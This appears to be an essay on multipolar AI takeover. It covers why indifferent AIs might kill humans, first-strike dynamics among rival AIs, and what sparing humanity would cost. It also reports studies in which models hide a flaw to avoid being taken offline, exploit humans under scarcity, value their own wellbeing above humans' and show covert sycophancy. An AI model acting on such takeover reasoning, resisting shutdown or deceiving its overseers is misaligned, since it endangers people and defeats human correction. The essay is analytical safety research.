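# Multipolar AI takeover and the odds that some AI pays to preserve humans

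## AI takeover by one system or by many, and why indifferent AIs would kill people

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effectively all power over Earth's civilization, against the wishes of the people living in it. Writers on the subject often picture a single AI doing this, but many companies are building advanced AI at once, so several AIs with different goals might end up sharing power instead. It isn't obvious whether humans would be safer under several AIs than under one. If keeping humans alive takes few resources, perhaps only one AI has to care enough to provide them, and having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one does. But AIs that compete with each other may have little to spare, and those that use resources on humans may lose out to those that don't.

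### What the terms cover

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines a takeover fairly narrowly. The AIs must be going egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans can be controlling them, so a general who seizes a country with obedient AI soldiers has staged a human coup. The definition also excludes cases where AIs gain their power through deals with people and then largely keep those deals.

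The outcome of an AI takeover is unipolar if one AI, or a set of copies acting as one, holds effectively all the power. It is multipolar if several AIs with different goals share power and none can overrule the rest. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge calls roughly these two outcomes AI monotheism and AI polytheism.

People often confuse three things that a takeover might do to humanity. Disempowerment means that humans survive but no longer decide their own future. Mass death means that a large share of humans die. Extinction means that all of them die, though Redwood Research's essay counts only deaths that the takeover causes within 300 years. The essay also counts it as death if someone's mind is rewritten without consent until they are effectively another person. Losing a livable Earth is a separate outcome, because an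 AI could boil the oceans and still keep some humans alive in a shelter.

An AI takeover disempowers humans by definition, whether one AI carries it out or fifty. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft paper that humans are less likely to lose their power in a multipolar outcome, except in long wars among AIs, where people could die as bystanders. But they assume a mixed population, with one AI in ten aligned in their main thought experiment, and they think humans could have some influence within a coalition, as small states do. If misaligned AIs hold all the power, most of their argument no longer applies, and the number of AIs mainly affects who survives.

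### Why an AI that doesn't care would kill people

One can expect an AI takeover to cause mass death without assuming that the AI hates anyone. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares 2023) limits itself to what an AI completely indifferent to humans would do to them while pursuing something else. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers that it would use up the things they live on. He still held this view shortly before his 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, when he told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

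Industry is probably the most plausible way for this to happen. In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who disagrees with much of it, called climate damage from rapid industrialization both more important and easier to believe than the engineering around the sun that Soares had stressed. Part of that damage follows from basic physics. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A planet loses heat by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it has to get warmer. Clean power doesn't help with this, because a fusion plant adds heat just as a coal plant does. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the relation in one equation:

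$$\frac{\Delta T}{T_0} = \left(1 + \frac{4}{1-A}\,\frac{Q}{S}\right)^{1/4} - 1$$

Here $T_0$ is the average surface temperature without the extra heat (288 K, or 15 °C), $\Delta T$ is the warming, $Q$ is the waste heat per square metre of the planet's surface, $S$ is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre) and $A$ is the fraction of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3. Today $Q$ is roughly 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from human-emitted greenhouse gases, so waste heat adds little to warming so far. Solving for $Q$ at the three levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam discuss gives the following.

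| Warming | Likely consequence | Waste heat (W/m²) | Doublings of today's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | possible collapse of global biodiversity | 20 | 9 |
| 12 °C | large areas too hot for humans and other placental mammals | 42 | 10 |
| 42 °C | the planet begins to lose its water | 172 | 12 |

At 2 percent growth a year, about the average of the industrial era, nine doublings take more than three centuries. An economy without human workers might grow faster. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, published in AI Frontiers, describes a fully automated economy whose physical output doubles roughly every year. If energy use kept pace and the factories stayed on Earth, that economy would reach the first line of the table in year nine and the last in year twelve.

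Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, carry a similar calculation up to a surface temperature of 100 °C. They find that energy use would have to grow by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, which takes 67 years at 15 percent a year and would take about fourteen at one doubling a year. (Their starting point works out to the temperature of an Earth with no greenhouse effect, about 255 K. Starting from the real 288 K brings the boiling point one doubling closer.)

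These models are crude, giving the whole planet one temperature, and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Balbi and Lingam think theirs understates the warming because it leaves out the changes industry would also make to the atmosphere. Exponential growth is also hard to offset with better engineering. If growth continued at one doubling a year, cutting the waste heat from every machine by a factor of ten would delay the warming by a little over three years. An AI would have reasons to keep its hardware cool, but hardware can tolerate temperatures that people and wheat can't.

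An AI that ran on sunlight already falling on Earth would add much less heat, but its solar panels would compete with plants. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures imply that about thirteen doublings of present energy use would take all the sunlight Earth intercepts, and farmland would run out well before that. Perfectly black panels over Earth's entire surface would also warm it by about 27 °C, by Balbi and Lingam's equation, because they would absorb light that the ground and clouds now reflect.

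Moving the factories into space avoids the heat but could eventually deprive Earth of sunlight. Soares points out that an AI that surrounds the sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere) would cause the biosphere to freeze without directly attacking anyone. Energy use would have to double about 44 times from today's level to reach the sun's whole output, so this danger would come later than the heat.

He also argues that the AI could burn the biosphere as fuel. He guesses that a square metre of it holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, but says he hasn't checked the figure in years. To the objection that asteroids and the sun hold far more energy, he replies that an indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between sources and would harvest anything that yields more energy than the harvesting uses. I think we can accept this logic and still consider it the least important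 part of the case, because Christiano considers the gain negligible compared with what the AI would lose by delaying industrial growth, and the argument from industry works without it.

The last motive is to stop people, who have just built one superintelligence, from building another. Soares thinks humans alone might not threaten the first AI, but a second one they built could. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching all of them forever while they try to evade surveillance. A commenter on his post disagrees, arguing that guarding every living human with several superintelligences would add little to the resources needed to feed the humans. The motive seems strongest for an AI that has only just won and isn't yet strong enough to withstand mistakes.

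Soares uses horses to explain why an AI might not keep humans alive to trade with them. The number of horses fell steeply once people had cars, and those that no longer have an economic use survive because some people like having them around. An AI that can rearrange matter well enough can likewise build something more useful to it than a human worker, and from then on humans survive only if some AI wants them to.

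All of this assumes that the AIs are completely indifferent to people, as Soares insists repeatedly in the discussion under the post. Others who are far more hopeful than he is, such as Redwood Research, agree that if AIs hold all the power, don't care about humans and have no outside incentive to spare them, everyone dies, probably as a byproduct of industrial expansion. The dispute is over whether the AIs would care slightly, which matters because sparing people would take only a very small part of what they stand to own. If several AIs are in charge, a few that want rapid growth are enough to bring it about, even if most don't, unless the others agree on limits with them or fight them.

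### What decides how many AIs share power

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat this as a contest between one AI's first strike and another's defense. The first AI with enough power to threaten others has a reason to disable them early, since any rival that matures could interfere with its plans. The runner-up expects this, so it has a reason to prepare a defense. In their model, an attack permanently disempowers any AI that hasn't finished its defense and fails against one that has.

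Three durations settle the result. Attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out its strike, defense time is how long the runner-up needs to protect itself, and lag is how far behind the leader the runner-up started. Suppose both AIs take the same time $T$ to get from first existing to being able to act at all. The leader can then strike at $T$ plus the attack time, counting from its own start, while the runner-up is safe at the lag plus $T$ plus the defense time. $T$ appears on both sides and drops out, so a single AI wins when

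$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defense time}.$$

The head start makes a single winner more likely. The leader wins if its head start is longer than the attack takes, however quick the defense is. It also wins, even with no head start, if defense takes longer than attack.

Suppose the runner-up AI lags the leader by 15 days on average, and the average attack and defense times are 30 and 3 days. The runner-up would then be ready to defend itself on day 18, 12 days before the attack would land. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each duration a normal distribution, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days, and calculate a probability of about 0.003 that one AI ends up alone. If the average lag were 27 days, the probability would be 0.5.

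The probability is this small largely because the spreads are narrow. Nobody has ever observed an attack of this kind, so a standard deviation of 15 days for the attack time doesn't seem too large. With that one change and the original averages, there is a single winner about 22 percent of the time.

The two philosophers lean provisionally toward expecting long lags and slow defenses, which favor a single winner. Part of their reasoning comes from cybersecurity. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attacker gets in. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws can reverse that advantage. The lag shrinks when many developers are working close together, but it could be large if capabilities advance in unpredictable jumps.

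More AIs also make it harder for any one of them to win outright. The leader has to beat every rival before that rival's defense is ready, and it has to divide its resources among the attacks. An AI that doesn't know whether it is the leader has another reason to defend, because attacking while a rival is ahead may leave it exposed.

The model assumes that AIs don't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that a runner-up gains little from making concessions if the leader can accept them and attack anyway. If AIs can hold each other to their promises, the leader may gain more from trade than from war, and more AIs would survive to share power. Soares, by contrast, doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano differ on this because they disagree about how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive advantage.

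Whether copies of a model count as one AI depends on their goals. A developer may run a million copies of the same model. If they all have the goal of bringing about the same state of the world, their aims don't conflict, and they count as one party however many machines they run on. If that shared goal is indifferent to people, people are no better off than they would be with a single indifferent AI. But if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, or to have its own project succeed over the others, the copies are a million potential rivals. Copies might also start as one party and become several if their goals drift apart as they learn from different work.

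## What keeping humans alive would cost, and how much an AI would have to care

For an AI that has already won and has no rival to worry about, the main cost of keeping humans alive is time. Feeding and housing eight billion people takes very little compared with what the industry of a whole solar system could produce. But fast industrial growth on Earth would make the planet unlivable, so at some point the AI has to slow down, either to move people somewhere safe or to build its factories in space. (An AI racing against others could lose far more from the same slowdown.)

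### How a delay becomes lost galaxies

In a September 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thinks AIs would lose well under a billionth of all the resources they could eventually reach. Paul Christiano had made a similar guess in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, writing that killing humans might gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources, and that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year.

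Neither of them spells out how a month turns into a fraction of a billionth, but cosmology gives us a way to check. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how much of the universe anyone starting from Earth could ever affect. The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so many galaxies are already too far away for even light to reach. Light that leaves today can get to galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, and there are about 20 billion of those. The radius shrinks by roughly one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the volume lost each year is about three times the fraction of the radius lost:

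$$3 \times \frac{1}{16.5\ \text{billion}} \approx \frac{1}{5.5\ \text{billion}}$$

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. At that rate, Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth of everything reachable corresponds to delays of about two days to five years. The one-month delay that he and Greenblatt have in mind would lose about one part in 60 billion.

The fraction of reachable galaxies lost to each year of waiting hardly depends on how fast the AI's spacecraft are. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, but a year's delay would still lose about the same share. The calculation depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. Ord describes this as the most widely accepted model but says it isn't settled.

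He also points out that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion. An AI planning a project that lasts billions of years might well spend more than a year checking its designs, even if there were no humans to save.

Once people are safe, letting them keep what they need would take even fewer resources. Ord's power figures imply that Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost none of the light. In the long run it could give humans the whole sun. By Ord's count, each second of delay in expanding through space loses thousands of stars, so giving up one star would lose the AI less than a delay of a thousandth of a second. Christiano estimates that guarding against humans would take much less than a trillionth of even a moderately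 advanced civilization's resources.

Some people think these figures leave out the computation needed to take humans into account. One commenter argues that an AI that cares about humans has to include them in every model and plan, and that the added complexity would take more computation than sparing them is worth. This seems right for plans about Earth, especially early on, when humans are still a large part of the AI's world. But plans for a galaxy a billion light years away don't need to include humans.

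### Shelters, uploads or a living Earth

An AI could keep humans alive by preserving Earth and leaving them there, moving them into shelters, or scanning their brains and running them as software, which people in this debate call uploading. Greenblatt ranks preserving Earth as the option that would take the most resources and uploading as the one that would take the least. The table combines his guesses with Ord's rate of loss.

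| What the AI preserves | Delay | Share of reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| people as uploads | about 2 days | 1 in a trillion | 0.02 |
| people in shelters | probably under a month | 1 in 60 billion | 0.25 |
| a livable Earth | probably under a year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |

He imagines the AI growing at full speed until it has enough industry to build shelters. If the environment is about to become deadly, the AI then pauses, moves everyone inside, and resumes growing, so the pause is the only delay. But the pause would have to be well timed, because with energy use doubling every year, Earth would go from dangerously warm to losing its water in about three years.

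To keep Earth livable, the AI would have to follow a different plan from early on. Another commenter suspects this is a much bigger sacrifice than rounding people up, because the AI would have to start its expansion from the moon and Mercury, where some delays are hard to avoid. Greenblatt replied that building in space should still delay the AI by less than three years. A three-year delay would lose it about ten galaxies, or a little over half a billionth of those it could otherwise reach.

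The estimate for uploads is the least reliable. Greenblatt's essay puts it at a trillionth of resources, perhaps less, and the two-day figure is just the delay equivalent to a trillionth. Scanning eight billion brains in two days would mean scanning about 46,000 a second, although the AI could do much of this without slowing its factories. When a commenter pressed him, Greenblatt said that shelters might require anywhere from the same resources as uploads to a thousand times more, since both mainly require the AI to wait while it collects people.

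Uploads also might not count as survivors. Redwood Research's essay counts uploading as death unless the person consents or would be fine with it on reflection, and Greenblatt agrees that a stored upload nobody ever runs is dead. Storing people without running them takes fewer resources than any option in the table, but if an AI cares only enough to do that, many people wouldn't consider themselves saved. Christiano thinks this matters if an AI will spend only a trillionth of its resources on humans, but that a billionth would be enough to keep them physically alive.

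### What makes a small cost large

All of these figures assume a patient AI, meaning one that values reaching a galaxy later about as much as reaching it sooner. Suppose an impatient AI discounts the future by 1 percent a year, which would be low for a human investor. Delaying all its plans by a month then reduces their value by about one part in 1,200, which is 50 million times the loss to a patient AI.

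Greenblatt accepts that an AI this impatient would not keep humans alive if it cared about them only slightly. He adds that impatient AIs have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans, because much of what they want would lose its value to them while they were still fighting for power.

An AI could also want humans to survive but never act on it. People and companies are bad at pursuing small goals unrelated to their main work, even when those goals take few resources, because somebody still has to notice the goal, plan for it and carry it out. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might handle such goals better, and he considers this failure plausible but unlikely.

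If keeping humans alive takes almost no resources, an AI might do it out of a slight preference for humans, but a very slight preference for some other use of Earth could outweigh that. Christiano's examples are an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant datacenter and one that doesn't like people much. The first AI could move humans to shelters and still build its datacenter, but shelters wouldn't satisfy the second.

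### Caring by share and caring by amount

An AI's caring share is the fraction of its own resources that it would give up to keep humans alive. The numbers so far don't settle how large that share has to be, though they make it seem that almost any concern for humans would be enough. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on fictional characters and on gods they don't believe in. On the same scale, providing shelters would be like humanity as a whole spending about $1,700 a year, and keeping Earth livable would be like it spending about $20,000 a year.

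But an AI that cares slightly about humans may not spend even a little on them. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay points out that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents won't spend 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples, because they'll buy peaches every time. A galaxy is a lot to give up, even if there are billions of others, and an AI that likes humans a little may like an extra galaxy much more.

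We can write the difference down. Let $R$ be everything the AI could reach and $c$ the fraction of it that sparing humans would cost. An AI with a caring share $s$ spares them if

$$s > c.$$

An AI that instead values human survival at some fixed amount of resources $V$ spares them only if

$$V > cR.$$

The AI's wealth doesn't matter in the first case, but in the second, the richer the AI expects to be, the more it has to care. For a month's delay, $cR$ is about a quarter of a galaxy. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, like ours, the AI would have to value each living person at more than three stars.

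Another reader of the essay accidentally shows how easy it is to fall short of this. The reader imagines an AI that loses one point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses, and expects it to slow its expansion to spare us. But killing all eight billion people would lose the AI only as many points as it gains from eight million stars. At three galaxies a year, it would accept a delay of at most about fourteen minutes to keep us alive.

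Greenblatt replied to the commenter who gave the peach example that he had meant the first kind of caring. By a small motivation he means that the AI will give up a billionth or a trillionth of what it has, and he'd call the fruit example a slight preference. He agrees that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter won't spare anyone, since that goal gives no priority to the people who were using the matter first. But humans mostly aren't like this, and he thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

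The commenter answered that this kind of caring makes sense for humans, and for minds that work like a parliament of competing drives, but is a poor fit for a generic AI trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards a system for its results). The commenter also worried that a model with a small chance of picking "preserve Earth" when asked a quick question may have almost no chance of sticking to that choice through a plan with many steps. If it had a one in a hundred chance of choosing to preserve Earth at each of five independent decisions, its chance of making that choice all five times would be one in ten billion.

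So the fact that keeping humans alive would take few resources doesn't by itself show that slight concern would be enough. One standard way to get an AI to spend a fixed share of its resources on humans is diminishing returns. If each doubling of resources for any of its aims is worth the same to an AI, it will divide its wealth among those aims in fixed proportions, however rich it becomes. Another way is a rule against killing, but the rule would have to cover deaths by side effect, since an AI could boil the oceans without intending to hurt anyone.

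### Whether slight kindness is likely

Christiano and Nate Soares have argued at length about whether a misaligned AI would be kind. Christiano uses "kind" narrowly, to mean caring enough about whatever weak agents exist to make a trivial effort to give them what they want. He measures kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend on this.

Christiano's main evidence is humans, who he thinks would collectively use much more than a millionth of their resources to protect the preferences of weak creatures. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we've observed, so it seems odd to be 90 percent sure that an AI would be a million times less kind than we are. Christiano also expects preferences to be messy. A mind with many loosely related drives has many chances for at least one of them to involve kindness.

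An obvious objection is that we've picked a human quirk and assumed that other minds share it. Christiano replies that this would be a fair complaint about art, since we'd only ask whether AIs like art because we do. But any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will kill them, even if the species itself isn't kind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, also objects that human kindness came from a long list of accidents that an AI wouldn't share, such as our need to trade favors and our habit of understanding others by imagining ourselves in their place. Christiano thinks a long list counts against Yudkowsky's conclusion, because the more separate causes can push a mind toward kindness, the more likely another mind is to have some of its own. For example, AIs learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers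 reward AIs for being helpful.

Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human drives while our ancestors were much less intelligent than we are, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. If kindness is a serious disadvantage in that training, he expects that enough training would eventually remove it.

Soares grants that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying our preferences in exactly the right way, we might have an enjoyable future. But he doubts that an AI that cared about us slightly would care in the right way. It could grant people's wishes, and then perhaps only the most careful would wish for things that left them alive and well. Or it could go by what people say they want, what they choose, or what they would want after thinking for a thousand years. Soares also asks whether such an AI would let a baby grow up if the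 baby hadn't asked to. He thinks there are very many ways to care about weak agents, and that most of them don't end with actual humans alive and well.

He isn't sure that humans have the kind of caring Christiano describes either. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures that understood friendship. As with the peaches, even a tiny sum won't go to the fish as they are if it could buy something slightly better. An AI that liked having humans around might likewise build an improved copy of humanity rather than preserve the original.

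Christiano thinks this misunderstands how ordinary kindness works. If you're trying to help some creatures and they hate what you're proposing, you try something else. You can find out that they don't want to die without a full theory of what they'd want after endless reflection. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests an even simpler value, respect for the boundaries of beings that already exist. An AI with that value wouldn't create humans, but it would avoid harming the ones it found.

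During the exchange, Soares said he had become somewhat more open to the possibility that an AI would keep existing humans around and warp them in some direction it prefers, instead of killing them. He still expected people to come to harm if an AI gave them power before they had the wisdom to use it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worries instead that kindness toward existing creatures might not survive reflection. A much wiser mind might see no reason to favor living people over the better people it could make, just as most of us no longer feel we owe anything to the spirits our ancestors believed in. Christiano answers that such strict impartiality is typical of utilitarians and rare in everyone else.

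I think Soares's examples are better evidence that people would live badly than that they would all die. An AI that grants foolish wishes will harm many people, but it's less obvious how that would kill everyone. The exception is the improved copy example, where an AI that likes humans has a reason to let the existing ones die. Christiano's evidence comes from a single species, so it's a reason to doubt that kindness is nearly impossible, but it doesn't show that kindness is likely.

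Humans might also survive because someone other than the AI cares about them. An AI could keep people alive in case it later meets aliens who would trade for them. Christiano has also suggested that humans who kept control of their own AIs elsewhere could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they've won, and reward the ones that treat their humans well. An AI that took this possibility seriously might spare people in case it was being tested. Greenblatt says that about 60 percent of his case for AIs having some motivation to spare humans comes from various kinds of trade, and 40 percent from what the AIs might want.

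A commenter on Redwood Research's essay gives the routes that depend on aliens only a 5 to 10 percent chance, because the aliens would have to care that these particular humans exist and not accept a trillion happy beings elsewhere as a substitute. Soares thinks most versions of these routes would involve selling stored copies of people, after something most of us would call death.

### How current models value human lives

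Researchers now have some evidence about what AI models prefer, though none of it measures a caring share directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two descriptions of the world they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options swapped, so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't look like a preference. They then fitted a score to each outcome, treating it as a bell curve to allow for inconsistent answers. The larger the model, the better these scores predicted its choices.

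To find out how a model trades one good against another, the team varied the quantities. For $N$ units of a good $X$, such as lives saved in a particular country, they fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

and looked for the quantities of two goods that had the same value. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The researchers note that the same model may deny having such preferences if someone asks it directly.

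These results are unpleasant, but they don't show indifference. A model that counts an American life as a tenth of a Japanese one still gives it far more weight than a billionth. The shape of the curve may matter more, because an AI that valued all its aims along such a curve and added the values together would divide its resources among them in fixed shares, as Greenblatt's argument requires.

On the same curve, each tenfold increase in lives adds the same amount of value, so on the scale from one survivor to eight billion, saving eight thousand people achieves about 40 percent of the total. An AI with these preferences might prevent extinction and still let nearly everyone die. These inferences take the curve very literally, though. Mazeika and colleagues fitted it to one kind of good at a time, and it may partly reflect how well a model tells large numbers apart.

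They also tested patience by asking models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum one to sixty months later. GPT-4o's answers fit a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. An AI that really valued the future this way would hardly mind adding a month to a wait of billions of years. But questions about imaginary money over five years are very weak evidence of how an AI would value time on that scale.

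The larger problem is that a model gives up nothing by stating a preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tried to fix this by making 20 models carry out, or at least begin, whichever task they chose. They found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, which matches the earlier study's finding for stated preferences. The choices were between tasks such as sorting lists and answering questions from Quora, so we can't infer from them what a model would give up to save a life.

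One of their results does resemble what worries Soares. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, even though such answers can be useful. The size of the effect implies that a model choosing between such a question and an otherwise similar one would pick the first only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. An AI that cared about humans in this way might care more about pleasing them, or avoiding their displeasure, than about how their lives go.

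*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) put 11 models in a simulated struggle for survival, where they could use permitted resources, cooperate, or take a forbidden resource that humans critically needed. Some models behaved ethically, some exploited the humans, and others changed with the circumstances. Many behaved worse when resources were scarce. This is a much harder test than a victorious AI would face, because the models risked their own survival, while a victorious AI would give up only a billionth of its wealth. The results are more relevant to AIs whose survival is still under threat.

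Models may also describe their choices differently depending on how someone asks. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-405B plays an AI that monitors the ethics of military systems and discovers a flaw in itself. If it reports the flaw, it will be taken offline and rebuilt. When asked for its "superficial choice", it reports the flaw, but when asked for its "inner choice", it hides the flaw and manipulates its assessments of new weapons. The model wrote both answers, so the inner one isn't necessarily closer to what it would do, but the difference is a reason not to rely on a single questionnaire.

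Nearly all these measurements test models individually, and models may judge differently in groups. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models gave more utilitarian judgments after discussing moral dilemmas together than the same kinds of models did alone, though the size of the shift varied a lot between models. If the shift carried over to real decisions, several AIs deliberating together might be more willing than any one of them alone to give up existing humans for something they considered better.

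## Why more AIs could raise the chance that one of them cares

A misaligned AI might care about people slightly or not at all, and we can't tell from tests of current models which to expect. But if several AIs share power, humans might survive even if most of the AIs are indifferent. AIs from different developers will probably have somewhat different values. If each has some chance of caring enough to spend resources on human survival, and if one such AI is enough, then every additional AI gives humans another chance. An AI counts as caring here if its caring share is larger than the fraction of its resources needed to spare humans.

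### Independent chances

Let $p$ be the probability that any one AI cares, and suppose that learning about one AI tells us nothing about the others. Each AI then fails to care with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. So the probability that at least one cares is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 0.2, the chance that at least one AI cares about humans is 20 percent with one AI, 67 percent with five, and 99 percent with twenty.

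Extra AIs help most when each one's chance of caring, $p$, is moderate. If $p$ is 0.9, humans are probably fine with one AI, and four more can add at most ten percentage points. If $p$ is one in a thousand, five AIs still give only about a half-percent chance that at least one cares. Having five AIs instead of one helps most when $p$ is about a third, raising the chance from 33 to 87 percent. So someone as pessimistic about AI kindness as Soares, or someone nearly sure that any AI would be kind, has little reason to care how many AIs there are.

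Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use similar reasoning in a thought experiment where each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population of AIs survives instead, the law of large numbers implies that about 10 percent of them should be aligned, so humans almost certainly have some AIs on their side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans are more likely to survive in the second case. By the formula above, even a group of twenty AIs would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one aligned AI.

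They add that humans could survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs is aligned, but don't say how large that is. If one aligned AI in twenty is enough, humans are much safer with twenty AIs than with one. But if a quarter of the AIs have to be aligned, humans have only a 4 percent chance with twenty AIs, compared with 10 percent with one, and the chance shrinks toward zero as the population grows. In a large population, adding AIs helps humans if the share that has to be aligned is below the share that is aligned on average, and hurts them if it's above.

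Aligned AIs might cooperate to protect people because that is their purpose. If misaligned AIs take over, the best humans can hope for is AIs that care slightly about them, and it's less obvious that a small minority of such AIs would be enough to protect people.

### When one cause affects every AI

The reasoning so far assumes that whether one AI cares is independent of whether the others do. That holds if a 20 percent chance of caring means that training is a matter of luck and one AI in five turns out to care. But it could instead mean that we are 20 percent confident that the usual way of training AIs makes them care. In that case, either all the AIs care or none do, so having twenty AIs rather than one doesn't raise the chance that any of them cares.

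Christiano and Soares's dispute over how common kindness is among minds is mostly of the second kind. Creating more minds by the same process wouldn't change which of them is right.

An intermediate case is probably more realistic. Suppose there's a 50 percent chance that training leaves no AI caring, and that otherwise each AI cares with probability 0.4, independently of the rest. A single AI still has a 20 percent chance of caring. Writing $q$ for the chance that training allows any caring at all, and $r$ for each AI's chance of caring if it does, the probability that at least one AI cares is

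$$q\left[1-(1-r)^n\right].$$

This can never be larger than $q$. The table compares the three cases, with the same 20 percent chance for each individual AI.

| Number of AIs | Independent | Partly shared cause | All alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

If a shared cause partly determines whether each AI cares, each one that turns out to be indifferent lowers the chance that the others care. After five indifferent AIs, the chance that a sixth cares has fallen from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

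A shared cause also limits Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, because the law of large numbers applies only to the part of the outcome that varies independently from AI to AI. If their 10 percent is the chance that a shared training method works, a large population will be either entirely aligned or entirely misaligned, rather than about 10 percent aligned.

A multipolar takeover requires several AIs to be misaligned at the same time, which is a further reason to expect shared causes. If each of five AIs independently had a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, all five would be misaligned only one time in 100,000. A flaw in methods that every developer uses could misalign all five at once, and even a 1 percent chance of such a flaw would make that outcome a thousand times as likely. So if misaligned AIs end up sharing all the power, they probably went wrong for the same reason.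 That makes their attitudes toward people more likely to match, whether the shared cause left a little kindness in all of them or in none.

### Why AIs from different developers might be alike

The most obvious common cause is training data, since developers all use large parts of the public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares the forecasting mistakes of three companies' models, suggests two more: developers use human feedback in similar ways to make models helpful, and nearly all the models share the same basic architecture.

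Copying can also make AIs from different companies alike, so they don't always provide separate chances that one will care about humans. A developer can build on a model that someone else has released, or train a new model on an existing one's answers, and outsiders may never find out. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a pair of models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

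AIs may also do most of the work of building other AIs. If developers at five companies relied on the same model to write training data and grade the results, its quirks could end up in all five companies' next models. An AI that deliberately passed on its own goals would make those models even more alike, however many there were.

Kim and colleagues found support for some of these explanations when they compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Two models made the same mistakes more often if they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were about the same size. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for those factors. If that trend continues, the AIs able to take over would be more alike than two average models are today.

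### How alike current models' values are

Models' values also seem to become more alike as the models become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 models' preferences over 500 possible states of the world. The more capable two models were, the more closely their scores matched, and this held across different types of model. The researchers call this utility convergence and suspect that overlapping training data causes it.

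The models might agree less if the questions came up during real work. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on five models while giving each a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The ordering of outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which a model traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of about 2.5.

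A factor of 2.5 would matter a lot when choosing a model to advise a hospital, but it matters much less for survival, because an AI's caring share could be anywhere from zero to far more than the billionth that might be enough. Some of the variation was also common to all five models. They were all more favorable to poorer countries than they were on average when the task was to write a video script, and less favorable when there was no task. If the AIs in power all had similar roles, those roles would also make their values more alike.

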